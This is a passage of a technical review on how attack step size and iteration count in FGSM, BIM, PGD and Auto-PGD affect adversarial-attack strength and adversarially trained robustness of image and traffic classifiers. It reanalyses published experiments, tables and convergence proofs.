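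The perturbation with the highest loss may also not be one that fools the network. Cevher's lecture slides, *Challenges in Robust Machine Learning*, give an example with a picture of a dog and four classes. One perturbation lowers the probability of "dog" to 0.49 and raises "cat" to 0.51, so the network misclassifies the picture, with a cross-entropy of 0.71. Another lowers "dog" to 0.26 but leaves the other three classes at 0.24 or 0.25, so the network is still right, even though the cross-entropy is 1.35. An attack that maximised the loss perfectly would select the second perturbation and fail.

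The theorem also assumes a smooth gradient, which ReLU networks don't have. BIM can still run on them wherever the software returns a gradient, but the theorem's guarantee doesn't cover the networks in most adversarial-training papers, including those in the 2019 experiments.

*Adversarial flows* covers only the inner maximisation of adversarial training. It shows that the average of the worst losses on individual images equals the worst average loss over all data distributions reachable by moving each image by at most ε and keeping its label. It also proves that moving a whole distribution along a curve of maximal slope is equivalent to moving almost every image along its own such curve. Both results hold the network's weights fixed, so neither shows how robust the trained network is.

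### Does an exact attack give the right weight update?

The usual link between attack and training is Danskin's theorem. For a worst-case loss f(θ), the maximum of L(θ, δ) over permitted perturbations δ, it gives the rate of change when the weights move in a direction d:

$$D_d f(\theta) = \max_{\delta \in S^*(\theta)} \langle d, \nabla_\theta L(\theta,\delta)\rangle ,$$

where S*(θ) contains every perturbation that attains the maximum. If there is only one, the gradient at that perturbation is the gradient of f. Mądry and colleagues drew a stronger conclusion, that a step against the gradient at any maximiser lowers the worst-case loss as long as that gradient isn't zero.

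*Finding Actual Descent Directions for Adversarial Training* (Latorre, Krawczuk and colleagues, 2023) showed that this corollary is false. Cevher, a co-author, gives a counterexample with one weight θ, a perturbation δ between −1 and 1, and the loss θδ. The worst-case loss is |θ|. At θ = 0, every δ maximises the loss. If the attack returns δ = 1, the gradient with respect to θ is 1, and an update with learning rate η moves θ to −η. The worst-case loss then rises from 0 to η, however small η is.

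Since θ = 0 was already the best weight, no update could have helped. The failure is more serious with a second weight, because a helpful update can then exist. Let the loss be 3δθ₁ + θ₂, so the worst case is 3|θ₁| + θ₂, and start with both weights at 0. Lowering θ₂ alone would reduce the worst-case loss. But if the attack returns δ = 1, the update changes the weights by −3η and −η, and the worst-case loss rises by 8η. It rises because the update uses only the maximiser δ = 1, while δ = −1 is also a maximiser and would move θ₁ in the opposite direction.

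Latorre and colleagues propose Danskin's Descent Direction, which uses several adversarial examples for each image. *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* (2024) explains that the method looks for the best weighted combination of their gradients. In the two-weight example, δ = 1 gives the gradient (3, 1) and δ = −1 gives (−3, 1). Their average is (0, 1), and a step against it lowers only θ₂, as it should.

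Smaller attack steps can't solve this problem, because they only locate one of the tied maximisers more precisely. It is harder to judge how often ties matter in real networks. Like Mądry and colleagues, Cevher finds that different random starts lead to distant perturbations with similar losses. Similar losses aren't exact ties, and Danskin's theorem gives the right gradient when there is a single true maximiser. But near a tie, an update of ordinary size can still increase the worst-case loss. In the one-weight example at θ = 0.01, δ = 1 is the only maximiser, yet an update with a learning rate of 0.1 overshoots to −0.09 and multiplies the worst-case loss by nine.

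On CIFAR-10, the combined direction made robustness rise faster early in training for networks with smooth units and no batch normalisation (a standard layer that rescales a network's internal values). Latorre and colleagues report that ordinary PGD training still did better for networks with ReLU and batch normalisation, and that current theory can't explain why. Because the corollary is false, PGD training loses a common justification, but this doesn't show that it works badly.

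An exact maximiser still has some value because the gradient there is a valid subgradient, a generalised slope, of the worst-case loss. This follows from a version of Danskin's theorem for losses with kinks, which *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* (2023) uses. A subgradient step can raise the loss, as it did at θ = 0, but the next step brings the weight back. A wrong perturbation can be worse. If an attack on the loss θδ returned δ = 0, the weight gradient would be zero and θ would stop changing.

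### Training with an approximate attack

Since PGD doesn't solve the inner problem exactly, as *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) also points out, a useful theory has to start from a measure of how good the approximation is. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2019), in *On the Convergence and Robustness of Adversarial Training*, use the largest gain that a linear approximation of the loss still promises within the budget. For an attacked image x with original x⁰ and input gradient g, this is

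$$c(x) = \max_{\|x'-x^0\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\langle x'-x,\,g\rangle = \varepsilon\|g\|_1 - \langle x-x^0,\,g\rangle .$$

The measure c is zero when every pixel either has a zero gradient or has moved as far as it is allowed in the direction of its gradient. These are the same points where the flow comes to rest. For the earlier loss 2a + 0.7b − b², c is 2.6 after FGSM, 0.45 after four BIM steps, 0.14 after ten and 0.02 after thirty. In that example, once b has started to oscillate, c falls roughly in proportion to the step size, while the shortfall in the loss falls with the square of the step size.

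Wang and colleagues then suppose that the attack always reaches c ≤ δ, where δ is now a tolerance. The squared gradient of the worst-case training loss is zero at a stationary point. Let G be its expected value, averaged over T weight updates. They prove that, with a suitable learning rate and enough updates,

$$G \le \frac{A}{\sqrt{T}} + B\,\delta, \qquad A = 4\sigma\sqrt{L\Delta}, \qquad B = \frac{2L_{\theta x}^2}{\mu}.$$

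The first term on the right falls as training continues. It depends on the noise σ from training in batches, a smoothness constant L and the initial excess loss Δ. The second term is an error floor that further training doesn't lower. It is caused by the imperfect attack and is proportional to δ.

The floor follows from two assumptions. The first is that the loss is strongly concave in the image, meaning it curves downwards by at least μ everywhere in the box. The squared distance from an image with c ≤ δ to the true maximiser is then at most δ/μ. The second is that the weight gradient changes by at most L_θx per unit of distance in the image, so the squared error in that gradient is at most L_θx²δ/μ. The remaining factor of 2 comes from the analysis of the weight updates.

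If this theory applied, more accurate attacks would help until the floor was small compared with the first term and then add little, which would be a form of saturation in training. But the theory assumes strong concavity, which allows only one maximum in the box and so rules out the ties that Latorre and colleagues worry about. Wang and colleagues themselves describe the inner problem as typically non-concave.

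The assumption of strong concavity also fits badly with the near-linear losses that adversarial training produces. With at least four attack steps, Qin and colleagues measured a departure from linearity of about 0.1 on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. Under strong concavity, the departure would be at least μ/2 times the squared l2 length of the perturbation, and that squared length is about 3 at a corner of the box. So μ could be at most about 0.07, and the floor would be at least 30L_θx²δ. Near-linearity also makes a small δ easy to reach, so the true error may be low, but the bound doesn't prove that it is. A low training loss also doesn't guarantee robustness on new images. Experiments in the paper that derives the bound suggest that highly accurate attacks are unnecessary early in training and may even do harm.

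Two later proofs also don't establish how many sign steps would make the attack's error small on a deep network. *Robust Deep Learning as Optimal Control* (2020) includes a separate error term for the adversary's finite number of iterations, but makes similar assumptions. *Generative Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) proves convergence for a broader kind of robust training by assuming an oracle that solves the non-concave inner problem, and notes that an approximate oracle adds its average error to the bound. *Adversarial Training with Large Step Sizes* proves that the adversarial loss goes to zero on a constructed data set for any fixed learning rate, but doesn't address the attack's step size.

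Mianjy and Arora, in *Robustness Guarantees for Adversarially Trained Neural Networks* (2023), do analyse the attack's own steps. They study two-layer networks with leaky ReLU units, which shrink negative values instead of setting them to zero. Their attack uses ordinary gradient steps under an l2 budget ν and maximises a modified loss. The attack's step size η must stay below a cap that is inversely proportional to the squared size of the weights. If a perturbation exists that fools the network by a sufficient margin, the error term after T attack steps is

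$$\frac{4\nu^2}{\eta T}.$$

Below the cap, step size and number of steps affect the guarantee only through their product, so halving the step size and doubling the number of steps leaves the guarantee unchanged but doubles the computation. To bring the error term below 0.025 with ν = 0.5, the attack needs 400 steps at η = 0.1 and 800 at η = 0.05. A step size just under the cap therefore gives as good a guarantee as any smaller one, which is a provable version of the limit that Liu and colleagues looked for.

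The guarantee extends to the trained network, but only for data that a straight boundary can separate with a margin wider than the budget. Mianjy and Arora acknowledge that such data don't require a neural network. Their cap on the step size also falls if the weights grow during training, so a step size small enough at the start may be too large later.

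## Measurements of attack strength against fixed networks

None of these proofs gives a step size for an ordinary deep network, but experimenters can look for one by freezing a trained network's weights, attacking it with several step sizes and counting the errors. Liu and colleagues answered their 2019 question mostly in this way, and their curves flatten after five to ten steps. But under their rule α = ε/N, a smaller step doesn't give the attack any extra distance to recover from a wrong move, so it is hard to tell why the curves flatten.

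### The sweeps of 2019 and 2020

The 2019 experiments used MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, a set of small greyscale pictures of clothing in ten classes. For each dataset, Liu and colleagues trained four networks of the same design, one on clean images only and the other three on a mixture of clean images and adversarial ones made with FGSM, BIM(10) or BIM(30). They then attacked all four with BIM(N) for a range of N, using a budget of 0.3 on MNIST and 0.2 on Fashion-MNIST.

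Once N exceeded 4, the accuracy of the clean-trained and FGSM-trained networks fell below the 10% expected from random guessing, so it could fall little further. The BIM-trained networks kept much higher accuracy, which levelled off at N = 5 on MNIST and N = 10 on Fashion-MNIST.

In their 2020 paper, Liu and colleagues repeated the sweep up to N = 30 and added CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255. This time they plotted a ratio:

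$$\rho(N) = \frac{\text{error rate under BIM}(N)}{\text{error rate under BIM}(30)}.$$

They did this for one clean-trained and one BIM-trained network on each dataset, and all six curves levelled off at around N = 5.

The difference between two attacks can matter even when ρ is close to 1. A ρ of 0.98 means that the weaker attack's error rate is 1 percentage point lower if BIM(30) causes a 50% error rate, but only 0.14 points lower if BIM(30) causes 7%. The accuracies published in 2019 are enough to calculate ρ at N = 10 for several networks and compare it with the actual loss of accuracy. These networks include one trained with ATDA, a single-step method that penalizes the network for treating clean and FGSM images differently, and one trained with Liu and colleagues' own single-step method.

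| Dataset | Trained with | FGSM | BIM(10) | BIM(30) | Points lost from 10 to 30 steps | ρ at N = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | BIM(10) | 96.74% | 93.29% | 93.24% | 0.05 | 0.99 |
| MNIST | BIM(30) | 95.71% | 93.39% | 93.51% | −0.12 | 1.02 |
| MNIST | ATDA | 97.90% | 86.6% | 84.2% | 2.4 | 0.85 |
| MNIST | Liu's single-step method | 96.71% | 94.21% | 94.04% | 0.17 | 0.97 |
| Fashion-MNIST | BIM(10) | 74.93% | 67.45% | 65.96% | 1.49 | 0.96 |
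| Fashion-MNIST | BIM(30) | 76.98% | 71.12% | 70.75% | 0.37 | 0.99 |
| Fashion-MNIST | ATDA | 80.3% | 56.8% | 49.1% | 7.7 | 0.85 |
| Fashion-MNIST | Liu's single-step method | 79.85% | 70.74% | 66.03% | 4.71 | 0.86 |

ATDA has the same ρ on both datasets, although the extra twenty steps lower its accuracy by 2.4 points on one and 7.7 on the other. The table also shows that saturation depends on the network as well as the data. On Fashion-MNIST, ten steps are nearly enough against the networks trained on BIM, but not against the two trained with single-step methods.

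Images that the network misclassifies without any attack inflate the ratio ρ. For the BIM(10)-trained network on Fashion-MNIST, these make up 11.41% of the test set, so ρ is already 0.34 before the first step. Leaving them out lowers ρ at N = 10 from 0.96 to 0.93. The ratio also equals 1 at N = 30 by definition, so it can't show whether an attack with 60 or 100 steps would find more errors.

### No travel to spare

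Under the rule α = ε/N, a pixel that takes k of its N steps in the wrong direction ends at a distance of

$$\varepsilon\left(1-\frac{2k}{N}\right)$$

from its original value. With N = 10, a single wrong step leaves the pixel at 0.8ε, because it takes nine steps forward and one back. With N = 30, a single wrong step costs less and leaves it at 0.93ε. But if the gradient misleads the attack over the same tenth of the path, the pixel takes three wrong steps and ends at 0.8ε again.

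Some reversals are useful, as they were for b in the earlier two-input example. The attack is weakened when a pixel should end at the edge of its allowed range but its gradient points the wrong way for part of the attack. If the total step length were more than the pixel needed to reach the edge, later steps could make up the lost distance.

If the signs were random, N steps of ε/N would leave a typical pixel about ε/√N from where it started. That is 0.32ε after ten steps and 0.18ε after thirty, so smaller steps would make the attack use less of its budget. The random-walk rule for step sizes in *How many dimensions are required to find an adversarial example?* also accounts for the coordinate that moves furthest, which moves about 4.36 times as far as a typical one for an ImageNet-sized input. Checking that the largest change equals ε therefore doesn't show that the attack has used its budget.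 An ImageNet-sized input has 150,528 coordinates, and after ten random steps of ε/10, about 300 of them would have changed by the full ε by chance.

Real gradients are far more consistent than coin flips, but the 2019 and 2020 sweeps still change both how closely the attack follows the loss and how easily it reaches the edge of the l-infinity ball. The curve shows only the combined result, so it could be flat because neither effect matters any longer or because the two partly cancel.

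A second experiment in the 2020 paper helps to separate them. Liu and colleagues fixed the step size at ε/10 on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST and at ε/7 on CIFAR-10, ran the attack for thirty steps, and plotted the error rate after each step as a share of the final one. For the BIM-trained networks, the curves bent where total travel equalled the budget, after ten steps on the first two datasets and seven on CIFAR-10. At that point the error rate was only about 80% of its final value on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST and 90% on CIFAR-10, and it kept rising. On the first two datasets, the remaining twenty steps therefore raised the error rate by about a quarter. An error rate of 28% at the bend, for example, would end at 35%.

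Together, the two experiments imply a result that the paper doesn't state. BIM(10, 10) was about as strong as BIM(30, 30) in the first experiment and clearly weaker than BIM(10, 30) in the second, so BIM(10, 30) must also be stronger than BIM(30, 30), although both compute thirty gradients. With thirty steps on these networks, a step of ε/10 worked better than a step of ε/30 because it let the attack move farther in total.

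Liu and colleagues ran this experiment for a different purpose, to find out whether the intermediate images from an attack are strong enough to train on. In the 2019 version, which stopped after ten steps of ε/10, they found that most of the loss of accuracy came in about the first six steps. After six steps no pixel can have moved more than 0.6ε, so this result mainly shows how accuracy falls as the perturbation grows.

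### Sweeps with travel to spare

A cleaner test gives every step size enough iterations to reach any point in the box. Croce and Hein (2020) came close to this in *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack*, where they tuned PGD as a baseline for their own attack, FAB, which looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the predicted class. They ran PGD for 150 iterations with steps of ε, ε/2, ε/4, ε/10, ε/25 and ε/75, and kept the best of ten random starts for each step size. They attacked one normally trained network and two adversarially trained ones on each of MNIST and CIFAR-10.

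A step of ε/10 worked best on average. This was neither the largest nor the smallest step tested, so above some point larger steps made the attack weaker. The result for the smallest step, ε/75, is harder to interpret. Over 150 steps, ε/10 allows a total travel of 15ε, while ε/75 allows 2ε, the full width of the box. A pixel that starts at the wrong edge needs all 150 of the smallest steps to get across, so ε/75 may have done worse partly because it could not move pixels far enough.

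In the paper that introduced Auto-PGD, an attack that adjusts its own step size, Croce and Hein tested PGD with momentum, which carries part of each move over into the next. They attacked adversarially trained networks on MNIST and CIFAR-10 for 1,000 iterations, using steps from 2ε down to ε/100, so even the smallest step had a total travel of 10ε. With most step sizes, the loss stopped rising after a few iterations. Extremely small steps took longer to plateau and gave no better results. This is probably the best evidence that an attack's strength saturates as its step shrinks, because the smallest steps had enough iterations and total travel to do better.

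An average over networks can still be a poor guide to a particular one. *WITCHcraft* (2019) varied the step size of a 40-step attack on Mądry and colleagues' public CIFAR-10 challenge network, and found that tuning it made PGD stronger than they had reported. The paper's own attack, which draws its step size at random, did best with an average step of 3 for a budget of 8.

Step size may affect comparisons between defences less than it affects the accuracies themselves. *Robust Feature Inference* (2023) proposes a modification to trained networks at test time. Its main tests on CIFAR-10 used steps of ε/4. In repeat tests with steps of ε/20, the modification still improved the accuracy of all six networks, by 1.0 to 9.7 points.

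### Flat curves that mislead

A curve can also be flat because the attack has failed. The FAB paper gives the example of a CIFAR-10 network trained with a new loss proposed as a defence. The network kept 90.2% accuracy under PGD with step sizes of both ε/10 and ε/2. Someone who saw only these two results might wrongly conclude that the attack had saturated and that the network was very robust.

The attack was hardly moving the image. The network's class scores were so large that its probability for the true class rounded to 1, which made the gradient of the cross-entropy round to zero. Croce and Hein divided all the scores by a million, which restores the gradient without changing any prediction. PGD then left 12.9% accuracy with a step of ε/10 and 2.5% with ε/2. FAB, which doesn't depend on the scale of the scores, left 0.3%. The larger step was better for PGD on this network, even though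 ε/10 was the best choice on average.

Even when an attack has a working gradient, accuracy under it can level off well above the true worst case. Habibi, Ziu and colleagues (2026), in *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification*, tested a CIFAR-10 network with some internal randomness, using PGD with five restarts. Accuracy was 79.80% after 10 steps, 77.90% after 20, 76.51% after 50 and 76.10% after 100. The last doubling lowered accuracy by only 0.41 points, but images made by attacking a different network, a ResNet-50, lowered it to 70.59% without using the tested network's gradients. Habibi and colleagues accept that stronger attacks may lower the accuracy further.

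### An ablation on network-traffic data

Travel can also distort a step-size experiment in the other direction, if the number of steps stays fixed while the step shrinks. In earlier work, Rajhans and Khawarev had noticed that PGD seemed weaker than FGSM against classifiers for security data. To find out why, in *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks* (2026) they attacked a small network trained on UNSW-NB15, a set of records of normal and malicious network traffic. They had rescaled each feature to a standard deviation of 1, so a budget of 0.30 lets each feature change by up to 0.3 standard deviations.

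PGD always took ten steps, and only the step size varied. The robustness index is the network's accuracy averaged over ten budgets from 0 to 0.30, so a lower index means a stronger attack. The table also shows how many of the nine nonzero budgets the attack can cover in ten steps.

| Attack | Total travel | Budgets within reach | Robustness index |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, step 0.005 | 0.05 | 1 of 9 | 0.776 |
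| PGD, step 0.01 | 0.10 | 3 of 9 | 0.761 |
| PGD, step 0.02 | 0.20 | 6 of 9 | 0.724 |
| FGSM | equal to the budget | 9 of 9 | 0.713 |
| PGD, step 0.05 | 0.50 | 9 of 9 | 0.679 |
| PGD, step 0.10 | 1.00 | 9 of 9 | 0.674 |

PGD overtakes FGSM between step sizes of 0.02 and 0.05, the same range in which its steps become large enough to cover every budget. Once they are large enough, doubling the step size changes the index by only 0.005. With the smallest step size, the attack had almost no effect. The paper reports the network's accuracy on clean data as 0.774, but this is only roughly comparable with the ablation results because the ablation used a different test sample.

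Rajhans and Khawarev explain the result differently, but they miscalculate the total of ten 0.01 steps as 0.30, the largest budget, when it is 0.10. They also argue that clipping keeps PGD from reaching the boundary at small budgets, but clipping puts any feature that overshoots the boundary exactly on it. A step of 0.01 works properly at small budgets and is too small at the six budgets above 0.10.

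They conclude that the effect is specific to rescaled tabular data, but the same shortfall would occur with images. The training attack in *Robustness Within a Fairness Budget* has the same budget, step size and number of steps. They advise setting the step size to the budget divided by the number of steps. This would remove the worst of the problem, but the steps would then add up to exactly the budget, leaving no allowance for a step in the wrong direction.

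The ablation doesn't show that large steps follow the loss better than small ones, because it mostly measured what happens when an attack can't reach the limit of its perturbation budget.

### Shrinking the step during the attack

Early in an attack, a large step moves the input quickly across the l-infinity box and can take it out of a poor region. Later, a small step can bring the input closer to a local maximum of the loss. A fixed step size has to serve both purposes, so Auto-PGD instead starts with a large step and reduces it only when progress slows.

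Auto-PGD's first step size is 2ε, the full width of the box. Before momentum is applied, a step this large moves every pixel with a non-zero gradient to an edge of the box, so the attack begins by jumping between corners. In a run of 100 iterations, it checks its progress at iterations 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. At each check, it halves the step if fewer than 75% of the moves since the last check raised the loss, or if the step wasn't halved at the last check and the best loss hasn't improved since. After each halving, it restarts from the best image so far. If it halved the step at every check, the step would be ε/64 by iteration 93.

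Croce and Hein compared Auto-PGD with six versions of PGD on 43 defended networks. The six versions used steps of ε/10, ε/4 or 2ε, each with and without momentum. With the cross-entropy loss, Auto-PGD beat the best of the six on 32 networks. PGD with momentum and a step of ε/4, the version that most often did best, reduced average accuracy to 54.84%, and Auto-PGD reduced it to 54.00%. In most of the cases where Auto-PGD lost, the best step was the largest, 2ε, because the defence had made the gradients unreliable.

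The improvement from refining the step size is consistent but small. Changing the loss made a much larger difference. Average accuracy fell from 54.00% to 48.53% when Auto-PGD maximised a loss that is based on differences between the class scores and doesn't change when all the scores are multiplied by the same factor. An experimenter who wants a stronger test should probably try changing the loss before refining the step size.

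*Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent* disputes that adapting the step reliably helps, and reports that Auto-PGD often does no better than PGD with a fixed step, and can do worse. On ImageNet, it finds that fixed-step PGD usually comes within 1% of the accuracy measured by an ensemble of attacks that takes much more compute. The two papers disagree less than they seem to, because Auto-PGD can have an average advantage of 0.84 points and still gain nothing on many networks.

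The same paper explains why a fixed step stops making progress. When PGD can't fool the network, it often falls into a cycle on the boundary of the box. Once the image returns to an earlier point, the gradient is the same as before, so the attack repeats the same moves forever. In one CIFAR-10 example, the attack alternated between two images, and the cosine similarity between their gradient signs was about 0.7. Since no gradient entry was zero, about 15% of the signs flipped at each step. Breaking the cycle with a smaller step might lower the network's confidence without changing its prediction.

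Against undefended networks, the attack usually succeeds long before any cycle forms. With a step of ε/4, it needed a median of three steps to fool a normally trained ResNet-50 on ImageNet, and three steps can move a pixel by at most 0.75ε. This fits Liu and colleagues' sweeps, in which clean-trained networks saturated very early. Defended networks, by contrast, take thousands of iterations to fool on some images.

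### How gradient directions change along the path

If the curvature argument is right, small steps should matter most where the gradient changes quickly. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* measured how much the gradient's direction changes from one PGD step to the next in three small Fashion-MNIST networks, one trained on clean images and two trained adversarially with budgets of 0.1 and 0.2. For each network, it followed a 20-step attack on 3,000 correctly classified images, with steps of a quarter of the budget.

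Under an attack with a budget of 0.1, the average cosine between successive gradients at the start of the path was 0.758 for the network trained at 0.1 and 0.198 for the one trained at 0.2. The gradient on the second network therefore turned sharply within a single step of 0.025, though it became steadier later in the attack.

The experiment used only one step size relative to the budget, so it doesn't test whether the second network is much easier to attack with small steps than with large ones, as one might expect. The cosine also doesn't depend on the gradient's length. If the gradient is tiny, its direction can change completely while the loss barely changes, so a smaller step would gain little. The curvature penalty depends on the absolute change in the gradient, which the paper doesn't report.

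The paper's main conclusion is that steady gradients don't indicate robustness. It notes that the network with the less steady gradients kept 68.24% accuracy at a budget of 0.2, while the other kept 8.35%. But it measured the gradients at a budget of 0.1, where the two accuracies were 75.26% and 72.98%, so there is only a small difference in robustness for the gradients to explain. The comparison still shows that two networks of similar robustness can have very different gradient paths, so an attacker couldn't choose a step size from robust accuracy alone.

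### From attack curves to training

In 2020, Liu and colleagues concluded from their flat curves that training with about five steps is as effective as training with thirty. But they measured those curves only on networks that had finished training.

Training on BIM may have made the networks' loss closer to linear, in which case a few large steps would be enough. The curve might have been different halfway through training, or on a network trained only on five-step examples.

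Two attacks can also cause the same number of errors with different perturbed images. An error rate doesn't measure these differences, but the weight update depends on the perturbation of each image in the batch, including images that neither attack causes the network to misclassify.

The 2019 results also show the failure that Mądry and colleagues saw in FGSM training. When attacking the MNIST network trained on BIM(10), FGSM left accuracy only 3.5 points higher than BIM(30) did. But the network trained on FGSM examples classified only 2.13% of BIM(30) images correctly.

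## Experiments that train networks with different step sizes

Testing whether smaller steps produce a more robust network requires training several networks with different step sizes and attacking them all in the same way. A smaller step either reduces the total distance the attack can travel or requires more steps, and therefore more computation, so interpreting a result requires knowing whether the experiment fixed the distance or the number of steps.

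### Smaller steps with the same total travel

In 2019, Liu and colleagues made the most direct comparison, between networks they had trained on BIM(10) and BIM(30). The steps in each attack add up to exactly ε, so the thirty-step attack takes steps a third as long. When attacked with BIM(30), the ten-step and thirty-step networks had accuracies of 93.24% and 93.51% on MNIST, and 65.96% and 70.75% on Fashion-MNIST. Thirty-step training took about two and a half times as long.

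The paper says that steps below a certain size "only marginally benefit the adversarial training". That is fair for MNIST, where the gap is 27 images out of 10,000 and could easily be due to chance. On Fashion-MNIST the gap is 479 images. The smaller step cut the error rate there from 34.0% to 29.3%, removing about one error in seven. The same authors' 2020 paper describes a loss of just under 4 points as a reasonable trade-off for much faster training. The 4.8-point loss from using the larger step on Fashion-MNIST is also a trade-off, but some users would not accept it.

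Liu and colleagues concede that the thirty-step network is "more defensive" on Fashion-MNIST, but add that its advantage doesn't increase with the number of steps in the test attack. In their own table, however, the advantage grows from 2.05 points under FGSM to 3.67 under BIM(10) and 4.79 under BIM(30). The thirty-step network didn't do better only because it was tested on the attack it had trained on, since it was also ahead under BIM(10), which the other network had trained on. It was less accurate on clean Fashion-MNIST images, however, at 86.52% against the other network's 88.59%.

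Two step sizes aren't enough to show where smaller steps stop helping. If there is such a point on Fashion-MNIST, this pair suggests that it lies beyond ten steps, although the attack curves for the same dataset had already levelled off at ten. The 2020 paper recommends about five steps for training, but neither paper trains a network with that many. The 2020 paper's iterative baselines on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST used thirty steps of ε/10. The 2019 comparison also has only one network per setting. Its test attacks could move a pixel by ε only if every step went in the same direction, so all the accuracies are probably too high.

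The choice of test attack can change the ranking of training methods. Gowal and colleagues (2020), in *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples*, give the example of a network that kept 71.08% accuracy under twenty-step PGD but only 60.63% under a stronger set of attacks. That set runs Auto-PGD for 100 steps with five restarts on each of two losses, then another attack for 200 steps with ten restarts. They used it to test wide residual networks they had trained on CIFAR-10 with one to sixteen PGD steps, at a budget of 8/255. The last column of the table covers networks also trained on 500,000 extra images that another network had labelled.

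| Steps | Step size | Total travel ÷ budget | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Robust accuracy with extra images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10/255 | 1.25 | 70.31% | 33.48% | 41.79% |
| 2 | 5/255 | 1.25 | 87.84% | 47.75% | 53.93% |
| 4 | 2.5/255 | 1.25 | 87.98% | 47.91% | 55.49% |
| 8 | 1.8/255 | 1.79 | 86.32% | 50.05% | 57.93% |
| 10 | 1.8/255 | 2.23 | 84.85% | 50.80% | 58.41% |
| 16 | 1.8/255 | 3.57 | 85.90% | 51.31% | 58.87% |

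Total travel is the same in the top three rows, so comparing them isolates the effect of finer steps as well as any published experiment does. Going from one step to two raised robust accuracy by 14 points. Going from two to four takes about two-thirds more computation and raised it by only 0.16 points without the extra images, but by 1.56 points with them.

To judge such differences, Gowal and colleagues trained the ten-step network ten times. Its robust accuracy varied by about 0.23 points without the extra images and 0.25 with them. The gain of 0.16 is therefore indistinguishable from zero. The gain of 1.56 looks real, unless networks trained with two or four steps vary much more than those trained with ten. With the same budget, architecture and test attack, how much halving the step size helped therefore depended on the training data.

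### The same number of steps with different travel

If the number of steps is fixed instead, every network takes the same amount of computation to train. In 2020, Liu and colleagues trained networks this way on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, using thirty PGD steps with step sizes from ε/30 to ε/10, so the steps added up to between ε and 3ε. They plotted the networks' accuracy under BIM and PGD attacks. To their surprise, training with the smallest steps could produce a significantly worse network on Fashion-MNIST.

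They suspect PGD's random start. It adds a perturbation that has nothing to do with the loss, and an attack with little travel can't remove all of it. Some arithmetic shows how large this effect could be. Suppose that a pixel's gradient keeps the same sign throughout the attack, that its starting point is uniformly random in the box, and that total travel is Tε, with T no more than 2. Then

$$\text{share of pixels that stop short of the edge} = 1-\frac{T}{2}, \qquad \text{average shortfall} = \varepsilon\left(1-\frac{T}{2}\right)^2 .$$

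With thirty steps of ε/30, T is 1, so half the pixels stop short of the edge, and the average shortfall over all pixels is a quarter of the budget. With thirty steps of ε/20, a quarter of the pixels stop short and the average shortfall is a sixteenth of the budget. With thirty steps of ε/15 or larger, every pixel can reach the edge. BIM starts at the original image, so under the same assumption every pixel can reach the edge even at T = 1. This may be why thirty steps of ε/30 worked well in the 2019 BIM experiment and badly in the 2020 PGD experiment. The two explanations are therefore the same, because the random start does harm when travel is too short to undo it.

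Lack of travel can't be the whole explanation, though. The arithmetic is the same for MNIST, where Liu and colleagues don't report the problem. And in their main results on Fashion-MNIST, a PGD-trained network with travel of 3ε did worse than a BIM-trained network with the same step size and number of steps. Under a forty-step BIM attack, the PGD-trained network had 64.59% accuracy and the BIM-trained one 69.71%. Under a forty-step PGD attack, the gap was less than a percentage point. Lack of travel can't cause a difference at 3ε. The difference could be an accident of a single training run, and Liu and colleagues left a fuller analysis of the random start to future work.

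Wang and colleagues ran a similar sweep on CIFAR-10 in 2019, using a small eight-layer network and a budget of ε = 8/255. They kept the number of steps at twenty and tried step sizes from ε down to ε/8. Networks trained with steps of ε/2 or ε/4 were the most robust against every test attack, and the network trained with ε/8 was the least robust, behind even the one trained with steps of ε.

The paper is inconsistent about the number of steps. It describes the sweep as using twenty, but later refers to the best and worst networks from it as trained with ten. Twenty steps of ε/8 add up to 2.5ε, which is more than the box's width of 2ε, so the poor result would be evidence against small steps themselves. Ten steps add up to only 1.25ε. With a random start, 37.5% of pixels would then stop short of the edge of the box even if no gradient ever changed sign, and the average shortfall over all pixels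 would be 14% of ε.

Wang and colleagues explain the ranking with their measure c, which is zero when the attack has reached a local maximum. In the last training epoch, c was closer to zero for the networks trained with ε/2 and ε/4, while the distribution of the loss was almost the same for all the networks. But c also depends on how much of the allowed perturbation is unused, because it adds up how far each pixel could still move in the direction of its gradient, weighted by the size of the gradient. An attack whose steps are too small and too few to add up to ε therefore has a high c, however accurately it follows the loss. So the networks with low c may have been more robust because their training attacks followed the loss more accurately or because those attacks could move far enough. The test attacks were PGD with the same range of settings as in training, which is a weak test by current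 standards.

Two other sweeps with ten steps add little. In *Attacks Which Do Not Kill Training Make Adversarial Learning Stronger*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2020) propose "friendly" adversarial training, which stops the attack on an image soon after the network misclassifies it. In an appendix, they trained a small network and a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with step sizes from 0.003 to 0.015 and at most ten steps, using both standard adversarial training and a version of their method that doesn't clip the image back into the budget. Without clipping, the step size also limits the size of the perturbation. Ten steps of 0.003 can move a pixel by 0.03, just under the usual budget of 0.031, while ten steps of 0.015 can move it by 0.15, almost five times the budget. The curves for the friendly networks therefore mix the effect of finer steps with that of a smaller perturbation. The tests included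 PGD with 100 steps, a more demanding test than those in the earlier sweeps.

More recently, *TAET* (2025) compared step sizes of 1/255, 2/255 and 3/255, using ten attack steps in each case. It trained a ResNet-18 on a version of CIFAR-10 in which some classes have far fewer images than others, with 40 epochs on clean images followed by 60 on adversarial images. The budget ε was 8/255. The attack starts almost exactly at the original image, so even the smallest steps, which add up to 1.25ε, can reach the edge of the box.

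| Step size | Total travel ÷ budget | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD | Accuracy under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 1.25 | 74.25% | 35.11% | 31.17% |
| 2/255 | 2.50 | 73.13% | 35.60% | 31.05% |
| 3/255 | 3.75 | 73.29% | 36.20% | 37.74% |

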